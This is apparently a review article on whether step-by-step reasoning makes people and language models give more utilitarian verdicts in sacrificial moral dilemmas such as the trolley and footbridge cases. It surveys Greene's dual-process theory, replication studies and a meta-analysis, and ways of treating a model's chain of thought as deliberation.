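# Step-by-step reasoning and dual-process effects in language models' moral judgments

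## The dilemmas, the dual-process theory and the ways a language model can answer

Dual-process theory in moral psychology holds that people reach moral verdicts through two processes, one quick and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, and his collaborators developed the best-known version from 2001 onwards. On their account, the quick process upholds moral rules, such as the rule against killing, and the slow one favours whatever saves the most lives. If so, reflection should make people more utilitarian. Large language models can now reason at length in writing before they answer, and researchers have begun to ask whether this makes them more utilitarian too.

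Psychologists still dispute the human half of that question. The half about language models is also hard to answer, because a model can "reason" in several senses that an experimenter has to distinguish.

### The switch and the footbridge

Most of the research uses sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a very large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him off, which kills him. Both actions kill one person to save five, yet people typically accept pulling the lever and reject the push.

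Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, presented both cases to 70,000 website visitors. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. In a variant called the loop, where the lever sends the trolley towards one worker whose body will stop it, 72% endorsed it. The three cases ranked in the same order in every country. Awad and colleagues point to two differences that could explain this order. The large man's death is the means of saving the five, while the worker's death in the switch case is a side effect, and only the footbridge case requires pushing someone. The loop involves no pushing, but it is hard to say whether the worker's death is a means or a side effect, which may be why its support falls between the other two.

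The 51% figure doesn't fit well with the usual summary that people reject the push. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men. But Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen for decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. Anyone who compares a model with "the human answer" therefore has to say which humans they mean. The wording of the question also matters, because a person could reasonably answer different versions differently. Visitors to this survey were asked what the man in the picture should do, while participants in other studies are asked what they themselves would do or whether the act is morally acceptable.

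### What the labels mean

In this literature, a utilitarian verdict endorses the harm that would let more people survive, and a deontological verdict rejects it. The names come from two families of ethical theory. Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, while deontologists hold that some acts, such as using a person merely as a means, can be wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. The labels describe only the answer, whatever motive or theory lies behind it. Human subjects rarely decline to answer, but a language model may do so because of its safety training. Such a safety refusal is not a moral verdict, so counting it as deontological gives the wrong totals.

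Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015) that the utilitarian label is misleading even when applied to people. Utilitarianism demands the greatest possible welfare overall, and it counts a stranger's welfare exactly as much as one's own child's. Someone who would push the man off the bridge has set aside one rule in one strange situation, and may still hold rigid views about lying or property and put family first. Ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and allows a rule to be broken to prevent a great enough harm, so utilitarianism isn't needed to explain the verdict. Philosophers introduced the trolley cases as a puzzle within deontological ethics, explaining why one may turn the trolley but not push the man, rather than as a test of utilitarianism.

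In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who endorse sacrifices in moral dilemmas also show concern for the greater good in their other attitudes. In their first study, 194 Americans judged four dilemmas, including the footbridge, and then rated misconduct at work, such as an executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. People with a real concern for the greater good should, if anything, have been stricter about this misconduct. Those who endorsed more sacrifices were more lenient (a correlation of 0.25) and scored higher on a psychopathy scale (0.29). Both correlations are weak, and the one with leniency was no longer significant after controlling for psychopathy. A sincere utilitarian might also not object to breaking some business rules. Direct measures of impartial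 concern, including willingness to give money to people in poor countries and refusal to favour compatriots, provide stronger evidence that endorsing sacrifice doesn't reflect such concern. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that endorsing sacrifice was either unrelated or negatively related to these measures.

The warning also applies to language models. A model that endorses the push may have weighed five lives against one, or it may lack whatever stops most people from endorsing it. Both occur in humans. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in social emotion, give more utilitarian verdicts than healthy people. Kahane notes in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* that these patients also reach such verdicts faster.

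### Greene and Haidt on what reasoning does

Greene's theory holds that automatic emotional responses cause deontological verdicts and controlled reasoning causes utilitarian ones. The thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a strong negative emotion, which usually overrides the slower reasoning that favours saving the five. The thought of pulling a lever triggers a weaker reaction or none, so the reasoning determines the verdict. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, stresses that the theory does not specify which feature of the push triggers the emotion. The theory could hold whether that feature is the physical contact, the intention, or something else.

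Greene wrote that paper in reply to critics of his early evidence. In 2001 he and his colleagues had reported that people take longer to approve of a "personal" harm, such as the push, than to condemn it. The critics showed that the difference came from items that posed no real dilemma, where nearly everyone quickly said no. Greene conceded the point and relied on other findings, including that patients with emotional deficits give more utilitarian verdicts, that such verdicts go with more activity in a brain region associated with cognitive control, and that a distracting mental task slows only utilitarian verdicts.

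*On the Wrong Track*, an earlier paper by Kahane, separates the theory's claim that automatic processes produce deontological verdicts from its claim that controlled processes produce utilitarian ones. Either claim could be true without the other, so evidence for one does not automatically support the other. In his later chapter, Kahane argues that much of the research bears only on the first claim, about automatic emotional responses. He also offers a rival explanation of the rest. The utilitarian verdict in the footbridge case is counterintuitive, so the extra effort may go into reaching a counterintuitive answer, whether or not that answer is utilitarian.

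To separate the two explanations, Kahane and his colleagues added dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is the obvious one, such as whether to tell a lie to prevent harm. They asked 18 people for unreflective answers and called an answer intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. Then they scanned the brains of other people as they judged the cases. Agreeing to push the man and refusing to tell the lie are opposite in content, but both are counterintuitive, and they went with very similar patterns of brain activity. This is hard for Greene's explanation to account for. But it doesn't establish Kahane's alternative, since he acknowledges that the counterintuitive verdicts generally took no longer and showed no extra activity in the classic reasoning areas.

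The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that reasoning contributes much to moral judgment. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he proposes that a quick intuition causes the judgment, and that reasoning comes afterwards, when somebody asks for a justification. The reasoner then acts like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. Opponents of abortion, for example, tend to believe that life begins at conception. Haidt argues that their gut feeling could have produced this belief just as easily as the belief could have produced their opposition.

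Haidt's model allows private reasoning to change a person's mind. A manuscript version of the same article describes two ways this can happen. A person may override an intuition by logic alone, or may imagine another person's position, which triggers a new intuition that competes with the old one. Haidt expects the logical override to be rare and to occur mostly when the first intuition is weak. He thinks reasons matter more when people exchange them. He offers this account as a plausible alternative, not as established fact, and others have challenged it. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that reasoning can sometimes disrupt an automatic judgment while it is forming.

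Greene would expect people who stop to think about a dilemma to give more utilitarian verdicts, at least where a strong emotion opposes a large benefit. Haidt would mostly expect them to give the same verdicts with better arguments.

### Four ways for a model to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model keeps no record apart from this text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as "memory-less functions".

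In experiments on moral judgment, a model can say yes to a dilemma on one run and no on the next because its tokens are drawn at random, so a single answer means little. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, for example, averaged 20 answers per prompt from OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 from Anthropic's Claude-2. Each token depends only on the text before it, so a model's written reasons can influence its verdict only if they come first, and even then they may not. A model that writes its reasoning first also does far more computation before reaching a verdict, because each new token requires another round.

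A direct answer is a verdict that a model gives without writing any reasoning first. Experimenters usually get one by asking for a single word or letter. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, and the simplest way to get one is with an instruction such as "think step by step". The model is the same in both conditions, and only the text before the verdict differs.

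Reasoning-trained models produce a long chain of thought without such an instruction. They learn to do so in training, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems, more likely. If the moral verdicts of a reasoning-trained model and an ordinary one differ, the cause could therefore be the written reasoning or anything else the training changed.

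Some developers also offer a thinking mode, a setting that makes the same model reason before it answers. Comparing the model's answers with the setting on and off comes closer to a controlled experiment, although outsiders cannot always tell what else the setting changes and may see only a summary of the reasoning. Treating the direct answer as the model's intuition and the chain of thought as its reflection raises the separate theoretical problem of what intuition could be in a language model.

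### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that reasoning makes models more utilitarian may mean that reasoning changes a model's verdicts, that it makes them more utilitarian, or that two processes compete inside the model, as Greene believes they do in people. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Showing that reasoning changes verdicts requires the least evidence. The same model has to judge the same dilemmas with and without reasoning, enough times to show that the difference exceeds random variation between runs. An average can hide the effect. If reasoning changes ten verdicts from no to yes and another ten from yes to no, the overall rate of yes verdicts stays the same. A prompt that asks for reasoning also differs in wording from one that does not, so the wording itself might cause the change.

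Showing which way reasoning shifts a model's verdicts requires dilemmas beyond the two trolley cases. In both, the utilitarian answer is yes to acting, so a model that merely became readier to say yes would look more utilitarian. A fair test includes cases where saving more people means holding back. Statistical methods can also help. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, discuss the CNI model, which separately estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general leaning towards action or inaction. The test should also include Kahane's lying cases. If reasoning made a model more willing to push the man but less willing to tell a lie that prevents harm, it would be moving verdicts away from the intuitive answer rather than towards the utilitarian one. Researchers also cannot assume that reasoning shifts people's verdicts in a particular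 direction, since *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* found no general effect of time pressure or mental load on them.

Competition between two processes is much harder to establish, because a verdict does not reveal how anyone reached it. Quinlan and Cohen argue that inferring the process from the answer requires three assumptions: that people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, that each kind always leads to its own verdict, and that neither ever goes wrong. If a dilemma splits people evenly, half may have reasoned each way, or everyone may have guessed. Quinlan and Cohen make the same objection to process dissociation, a method that estimates utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately from answers to two kinds of dilemma, since the analyst still decides beforehand which answer expresses which inclination. The objection is fair when such methods are used to infer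 a process, but they can still describe how answers vary.

Greene grants that one system could, in principle, do the work of both by weighing the features of the harmful act against the benefit. Language models are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Fränken and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-2, like their human participants, rated harm as less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, which is one of the differences between the footbridge and switch cases. Their scenarios involved only mild harms, such as closing a popular park for renovation. A model might pick up this pattern from human writing without any inner conflict, so a gap between its footbridge and switch verdicts is weak evidence of how many processes produced them.

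Evidence that two processes compete would have to be a dual-process signature, a pattern that the theory predicts and simpler explanations do not. In people, one candidate is that mental load slows only utilitarian verdicts. In a model, the signature might be that an intervention disrupts one kind of verdict but not the other. Another possible signature is hesitation that appears in high-conflict dilemmas, where a strong aversion to the act opposes a large benefit and people split, and disappears when one side of the conflict is removed.

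## Human experiments with cognitive load, time pressure and reflection

Greene's theory claims that controlled reasoning produces utilitarian verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas. If it does, hampering reasoning should make those verdicts rarer, and encouraging it should make them more common. Psychologists have tested this by hampering reasoning with deadlines, with fatigue or stress, or with cognitive load, a second task that occupies working memory, such as memorising a pattern of dots. They have encouraged it by making people wait, telling them to think carefully, or priming them, which means putting them in a reflective frame of mind beforehand. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. The best-known early studies were small and mostly supported Greene's theory.

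### The experiments that supported Greene

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, tested 82 students on dilemmas like the footbridge. Under load, the students also had to watch a stream of numerals and respond whenever a 5 appeared. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, the researchers expected load to produce fewer utilitarian verdicts, but Tinghög and colleagues (2016) report in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* that these verdicts were as common under load as without it. Load slowed utilitarian verdicts by 0.75 seconds on average but did not slow deontological ones.

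Greene and colleagues found that cognitive load slowed only utilitarian judgments, and took this as direct evidence that controlled reasoning contributes to them. Their reading is reasonable, since mere distraction should have slowed both kinds of verdict. But the theory's more obvious prediction, that load would make utilitarian verdicts less common, had failed. Both results could be explained if people took the extra time they needed and then reached the verdict they would have reached anyway.

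In 2011 Suter and Hertwig gave some of their 67 students 8 seconds to answer and the others 3 minutes. The students under time pressure gave fewer utilitarian verdicts, but only in dilemmas where someone uses bodily force to harm a victim on purpose. Where the harm was a side effect, the deadline made no difference. Another experiment with 80 students replaced the deadline with instructions to answer intuitively or to deliberate, and the result was similar. Greene's theory predicts this pattern, but the samples are very small. With about 33 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a big effect in psychology.

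Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, pointed out two further problems. Suter and Hertwig had not clearly separated reading time from decision time. The utilitarian answer was also yes in all their dilemmas, so people in a hurry may simply have preferred to say no and do nothing.

In Cummins and Cummins's first experiment, 189 students read 20 dilemmas as text scrolling through a narrow window, which stopped them from reading ahead. Some then had about 4.4 seconds to answer, plus a 2-second grace period. Cummins and Cummins classed dilemmas as high-conflict if people without a deadline split over them and took a long time to decide. The deadline lowered the rate of utilitarian verdicts in these dilemmas, as Greene would expect, but it also lowered the rate in dilemmas to which most people answer yes, including the switch case.

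When they sorted the dilemmas by the kind of harm instead, the results fitted the theory even less well. The deadline reduced utilitarian verdicts from 43% to 36% where the harm was intentional and involved bodily force, and from 54% to 39% where it was a side effect and involved no such force. The theory predicts a larger drop for the forceful, intentional harms, because these should provoke stronger emotion. The difference between the two drops was significant only on a one-tailed test.

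Their next experiment addressed the concern that people might simply prefer to answer "no". Each of 65 students answered every dilemma twice, once within 6 seconds and once with no time limit. Half were asked whether it was appropriate to act, and the other half whether it was appropriate to refuse to act, which made "no" the utilitarian answer. In both groups, unhurried answers to high-conflict dilemmas were more utilitarian than hurried ones, with no reliable change in the other categories. Of the early results, this is probably the most favourable to Greene's theory, because it compares the same person's answers under both conditions and a preference for one word can't explain it. A third experiment gave less support to the emotional part of the theory. Students who rated pleasant photographs before deciding gave more deontological verdicts, although a pleasant mood should have weakened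 the negative emotion that supposedly produces such verdicts.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to increase reflection rather than hamper it. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They expected that people who had just solved such puzzles would distrust their first impressions. People who took the test before judging the dilemmas gave more utilitarian verdicts than people in the control condition. The samples were again modest, with 92 people recruited online and 72 students.

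### Larger samples and failed replications

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test of time pressure, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Each person judged four dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases. One group had 35 seconds to respond to each dilemma, and the other had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Utilitarian verdicts made up 48.6% of the answers under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay, a difference that was not significant and was in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction. In the footbridge case, where Greene's theory predicts the clearest effect, 25% of the hurried group endorsed the push, compared with 15% of the delayed group, a highly significant difference. In a dilemma about throwing an injured man out of an overloaded lifeboat, the hurried group was slightly less utilitarian.

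In their load experiment with 311 Swedish students, 46.0% of verdicts were utilitarian under load and 50.7% without it, a difference in the direction Greene predicts but not statistically significant. The difference was significant in only one dilemma, in which a hospital watchman can divert poisonous fumes from three patients to one. Among students under load, 69% endorsed diverting the fumes, compared with 80% of the others.

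Tinghög and colleagues' sample of 1,102 can detect quite small effects, but only if the deadline really cuts reasoning short. Their 35-second limit is long for a gut reaction, even if it includes reading time. They did check that time pressure makes people more intuitive, but they used a jellybean puzzle with a 7-second limit in a separate session, so the check is weak evidence that 35 seconds has the same effect on trolley problems. Some hurried people may also have misread the footbridge case, which would push their answers towards an even split.

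Baron and his colleagues questioned the response-time evidence that Greene had used in 2001, which was collected without a deadline. They proposed that people are simply slow to give an unusual answer, so endorsements of the push in the footbridge dilemma are slow because they are rare. If that is right, the difference in speed should vanish in dilemmas where yes and no are equally likely, whereas Greene's theory implies that deontological verdicts should still be faster. Baron's group found that the difference vanished. Baron and Gürçay (2017) then analysed 26 experiments that had recorded response times and found that speed did not reliably predict people's verdicts.

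This weakens any inference from slow answers to reasoning. It doesn't fully explain the 2008 load result, because an answer's rarity would not obviously cause load to slow that answer but not the other. The result therefore depends on replication, and the replication record is poor. Gouiran and Cova's *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (2024) describes the effects of load, time pressure and reflective priming as difficult to replicate. The papers it cites include a large replication project led by Cova, which repeated the digit task with 85 people and the Cognitive Reflection Test prime with 298, and a 2014 paper by Paxton, Bruni and Greene himself. McPhetres and colleagues, also cited, ran three experiments with 1,207 participants in total and concluded that reflection contributes to deontological answers among religious people.

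Rehren's meta-analysis pooled results from across the literature. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, and counted a result as positive if it went the way Greene predicts. The pooled effect was 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, *p* = 0.057), which narrowly missed statistical significance.

Even this figure may be too high. Small studies give erratic results, so if researchers published all of them, some would strongly contradict the theory, but Rehren found almost no such studies in print. One standard correction for the missing studies lowered the estimate to −0.02. Another gave −0.11, a significant effect in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction, but that method tends to over-correct, and Rehren prefers to interpret the result as no effect. The peer-reviewed studies averaged 0.08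 and the unpublished ones −0.05.

An average near zero could hide real effects in opposite directions. Individual results varied far more than chance would explain, and nearly all of this extra variation was within studies rather than between them. The same people under the same deadline can shift in opposite directions on different dilemmas, as they did in the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues. Rehren found somewhat larger effects among students and among Europeans (0.15 in both groups), but no version of the theory predicts either pattern, and comparing that many subgroups will produce a few notable differences by chance.

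### Whether the utilitarian answer comes first

Comparing hurried groups with unhurried ones shows how the average verdict changes, but not what each person thought before deliberating. To study this, Bago and De Neys (2019) used the two-response method, in which each participant answers the same dilemma twice. The participant first memorises a pattern of dots, then answers the dilemma against a deadline while remembering the pattern. The load and time pressure are meant to leave little room for deliberation. After reproducing the pattern, the participant sees the dilemma again and gives a final answer, with no dots to remember and no time limit.

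Each trial then has one of four outcomes: a deontological answer both times, a utilitarian answer both times, or a switch in either direction. Bago and De Neys found that in more than 70% of the cases in which people ended with a utilitarian answer, they had already given it under load and time pressure. If utilitarian verdicts came from reasoning that overrides an intuition, people in most of these cases should have started with a deontological answer.

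Bago and De Neys's finding is strong evidence against the idea that people need to deliberate to reach a utilitarian verdict, but it leaves open whether deliberation makes such verdicts a little more common. If 40 people in 100 start with a utilitarian answer and keep it, another 10 switch to it, and nobody switches away, then reflection has raised the utilitarian rate from 40% to 50%, as Greene predicts, even though 80% of the final utilitarian answers were there from the start. The finding is therefore compatible with the second experiment by Cummins and Cummins, in which unhurried answers to high-conflict dilemmas were more utilitarian.

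A defender of Greene could object that the early answers were not purely intuitive. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, points out that the deadlines in such experiments are usually 5 or 10 seconds, and that people may decide much faster than that. Adding the dots reduces this problem but does not remove it. People may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide some of the switching. But nothing about the final answer, including a wish for consistency, can explain why so many first answers were utilitarian.

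De Neys and others have revised dual-process theory in response to findings of this kind, including many from logic puzzles. In the older theory, intuition supplies one answer and reasoning may later replace it. In the revised theory, as Capraro explains it, intuition supplies both answers automatically. For logic puzzles, the revised theory holds that deliberation favours the logical answer when the two intuitions are about equally strong, and the stronger intuition when one is clearly stronger. In a sacrificial dilemma, one intuition opposes killing and the other favours saving more people, and the verdict depends largely on their relative strength. Gürçay and Baron similarly hold that both answers are intuitively available and neither comes first.

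Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, used a dot-memory task in samples of 141 and 151 people to test whether those who reject sacrificing some people to save a larger number are still sensitive to that number when they have no chance to reason about it. They argue that these deontological reasoners are intuitively sensitive to it. If they are right, hesitation over a high-conflict dilemma shows that two considerations compete, but both could be intuitive.

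### Instructions to use reason and instructions to give reasons

Some experimenters tell people how to think instead of imposing a deadline or a memory task. *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (Capraro, Everett and Earp, 2019) reports three such studies with 970 participants. In the first, 263 people read a short text praising either emotion or reason as a basis for good decisions, and then had to rely on whichever it praised. They then rated nine statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. Instrumental harm is a readiness to accept harming someone as a means to a greater good. Impartial beneficence is an equal commitment to everyone's welfare, even at great personal sacrifice, such as giving up a leg to save another person's life.

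On a scale from 1 to 7, people told to use emotion averaged 3.54 for instrumental harm and people told to use reason averaged 4.27, a difference of about half a standard deviation and many times larger than Rehren's average. For impartial beneficence, the averages were 4.14 and 4.02, which did not differ significantly. The three studies together supported the conclusion that intuition lowers endorsement of instrumental harm but not of impartial beneficence. So even if reflection makes people more willing to accept sacrifices, it may not increase the concern for everyone's welfare that Kahane considers central to utilitarianism.

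The size of the effect on harm is a reason for caution. Capraro himself warns that instructions that mention intuition or reason may lead people to give whatever answer they associate with the word. Someone who thinks of reason as cold and calculating might endorse more harm when told to use it, without reasoning any more than usual. That would also explain why the answers about generosity hardly changed. The first study also had no neutral group, so its result could mean that emotion lowered the scores, reason raised them, or both.

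Ng, Luke and Gawronski got a different result with a different instruction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes their three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. They asked some people to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, which varied in their costs and benefits and in whether a moral norm forbade the act or called for it. The researchers used the CNI model to separate these influences.

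Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to norms in all three experiments. It raised sensitivity to consequences only in the second, and it had no consistent effect on the preference for action. In the third experiment, another group thought carefully about their intuitions and showed no similar rise in sensitivity to norms. Time spent on the answers did not explain the effect, so searching for a justification seems to matter more than thinking for longer. The experimenters did not control which reasons people thought about, and "killing is wrong" may be easier to think of than a calculation.

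Under Greene's theory, reflection should mainly affect sensitivity to consequences. This is the closest human experiment to asking a language model for its reasoning before its verdict, and its result fits poorly with the expectation that reasoning makes verdicts more utilitarian. Together with the results of Capraro and colleagues, it also suggests that "use reason" and "think of reasons" are different instructions, even though both sound like requests for reflection.

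### How defenders can reply

Greene and his colleagues argued in 2008 that only high-conflict dilemmas can test the theory, because other dilemmas involve no conflict between intuition and reasoning. Many studies in the meta-analysis used milder dilemmas, which could have reduced the average effect. Rehren checked this by analyzing only studies that used exclusively high-conflict personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge dilemma. Their average effect was 0.05, which was not significant and no larger than the overall effect.

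A more promising reply is that the experimenters failed to change how much people reasoned. Deadlines are hard to enforce. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2023), average compliance with a 10-second limit on a series of questions was only about 63%. The meta-analysis also gives this reply some support. Studies that checked whether their method had worked, and found that it had, had an average effect of 0.11, which was significantly above zero but not significantly above the rest. But studies that combined several methods, such as a deadline and an instruction, averaged −0.09, significantly in the wrong direction, even though they should have changed people's reasoning the most. Rehren adds that if the methods don't work, the experiments that favoured Greene are uninformative too.

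The usual measure may also hide an effect of cognitive load. An ordinary dilemma makes people choose between avoiding harm and achieving the best outcome, so a rise in utilitarian verdicts may reflect more concern for consequences or less aversion to harm. Process dissociation separates these by adding dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports that in an early study with this method, memorising a string of digits lowered the utilitarian estimate. Across the 12 such studies that Rehren could pool, with 2,577 participants, the effect on that estimate was 0.11 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.23), so a modest effect remains possible.

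Defenders can also cite individual differences. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, or who enjoy thinking hard, tend to give more utilitarian verdicts, and Gouiran and Cova regard this correlation as more robust than the experimental findings. But most of these studies asked only whether the sacrifice was permissible. Royzman and colleagues (2015) also asked whether it was required, as a utilitarian should think it is. High scorers were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (correlations of 0.17 and 0.29) and no more likely to call it both permissible and required (−0.03 and −0.13).

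Gouiran and Cova suspect that reflective people are more lenient in general. In two studies, with 455 and 428 participants, reflective people also condemned minor wrongs less harshly, and this leniency helped to explain their verdicts on the dilemmas. A correlation cannot show that reflecting on a dilemma changes anyone's mind, because people who like to reflect may differ in other ways from people who don't.

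### The size of the human effect

If half of all people endorse a sacrifice when they can't reflect on it, an effect of 0.06 would mean that 52% or 53% endorse it when they can. The upper end of Rehren's confidence interval, 0.12, would raise the figure only to about 55%. By comparison, endorsement in the switch and footbridge cases differed by 30 percentage points in the survey by Awad and colleagues. An experiment with two equal groups would need roughly 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, and the largest in Rehren's collection had 2,686. This helps explain why individual studies keep disagreeing.

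Reflection therefore has at most a small effect on people's sacrificial verdicts, and it may have none. The effect could be larger for particular dilemmas or instructions, as the high-conflict results of Cummins and Cummins suggest, but nobody has yet shown which ones reliably produce a larger effect. The meta-analysis covers only judgments about what is right or acceptable. It excludes studies that asked people what they would do, which experimenters also ask language models. It pools verdicts rather than response times, so it does not test the slowing that Greene and colleagues found in 2008.

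Papers on language models nevertheless often cite the effect as settled, and treat a model as humanlike if it becomes more utilitarian when it reasons. A rise of 20 percentage points in a model's utilitarian verdicts would be several times larger than any effect the pooled human experiments support, so a model whose verdicts stayed the same would be closer to the average human effect.

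## Theories of what could correspond to intuition and deliberation in a language model

Deadlines and memory tasks hamper people's reasoning by taking away time or attention. A language model doesn't run short of either in the same way, so researchers who want to repeat the human experiments on a model must first decide what would count as its intuition and its deliberation.

Researchers usually treat a direct answer as intuition and a chain of thought as deliberation. In an early example described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave reasoning tests to ten generations of OpenAI models. The models answered fast by default, but could slow down and work through a problem in steps.

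### Short and long chains of thought

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a theory of the human mind. They suppose that people have something like a language model in their heads, which acts by continuing patterns it has learned. In their theory, a single network produces both intuition, which is an immediate answer or a short chain of thought, and deliberation, which is a long chain.

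The theory also explains why cognitive load interferes with deliberation. Each step of a chain has to occupy a shared mental workspace before the next can follow. Rehearsing digits keeps filling that workspace, which interrupts a long chain but hardly affects a short one. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in which load removed people's rationalisations of their moral judgments but not the judgments themselves.

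Their worked example is the bat-and-ball puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test. After the word "Answer:", a likely continuation is "10 cents", because the question looks like a simple subtraction. A longer continuation begins with the equations bat = ball + $1.00 and bat + ball = $1.10. Substituting the first into the second gives 2 × ball + $1.00 = $1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. The network is the same in both cases, but in the second its input includes the equations when it produces the answer.

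The theory can also account for a feeling of conflict, which Leibo and colleagues identify with high entropy. Entropy (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*) measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible next steps. Two continuations with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.29 bits. A network that assigned about equal probability to "yes" and "no" in the footbridge case would therefore be in conflict without containing a second system.

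The puzzle is an imperfect guide to the footbridge, though. It has a correct answer, which the equations reveal, whereas nobody needs a chain of reasoning to see that five deaths are more than one. Leibo and colleagues also don't claim that longer chains lead to better answers. In another of their examples, a supporter of gun control sees figures that count against it, calculates the ratios correctly, and then finds a reason to dismiss the figures, so the long chain defends the first answer. On this theory, a model that reasoned at length about the footbridge could reach either verdict.

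Another problem with treating a direct answer as intuition is that the model may have memorised it. Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, criticise the common assumption that intuition is whatever produces the wrong answer. When they asked GPT-4o what the bat-and-ball problem was, it gave the correct solution and explained how psychologists use the puzzle to study dual-process theory. Such a model may answer "5 cents" at once from memory. The footbridge case is also famous, so a direct verdict on it could repeat a conclusion that someone else reached through long deliberation.

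### Why an instruction to hurry does not work as a deadline

A four-second limit cuts a person's thinking short, but telling a language model in a prompt that it has four seconds does not stop its processing. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) raise this objection to their own experiment, which gave models such an instruction but allowed only one token in reply. They write that the route by which time pressure affects people is "blocked" for the models.

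Telling a language model to hurry makes it do slightly more computation. For each token it produces, the model passes the text once through a fixed stack of layers, and the instruction makes that text longer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper bound on the number of operations that must happen one after another in a single pass. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. The bound is 11,462 for a footbridge prompt of 128 tokens, and adding a ten-token reminder to hurry raises it by about 2.

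Written reasoning makes a far larger difference. In an ordinary language model, the last layer's results can reach the first layer only through a token the model writes. After the model has read the prompt, a one-token verdict takes one pass with no reasoning before it and *N* + 1 passes with *N* tokens of reasoning before it.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, counted the reasoning tokens that five models spent on each moral question with thinking switched on. The average was 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a sentence or two), 84 for GPT-5.5, 532 for Gemini 3 Flash, 912 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B (several pages). Each token takes one forward pass, so a verdict straight after the reasoning would come on about the 34th pass for Claude and the 2,640th for Qwen. Response time is also almost proportional to the number of tokens, according to *Large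 Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026).

These counts show how much computation a model could use, but the model may not use it well. There is some evidence that models write longer chains of thought for harder problems. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work on seven reasoning tasks, in which the length of a model's chain of thought correlated with people's response times, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar correlation for choosing between explanations, after controlling for the length of the question. But chain length and response time can both increase on hard problems even if different processes produce them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning-trained model DeepSeek-R1 often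 keeps checking its work after reaching the correct answer, so a long chain of thought about the footbridge case doesn't prove that the model took that long to reach its verdict.

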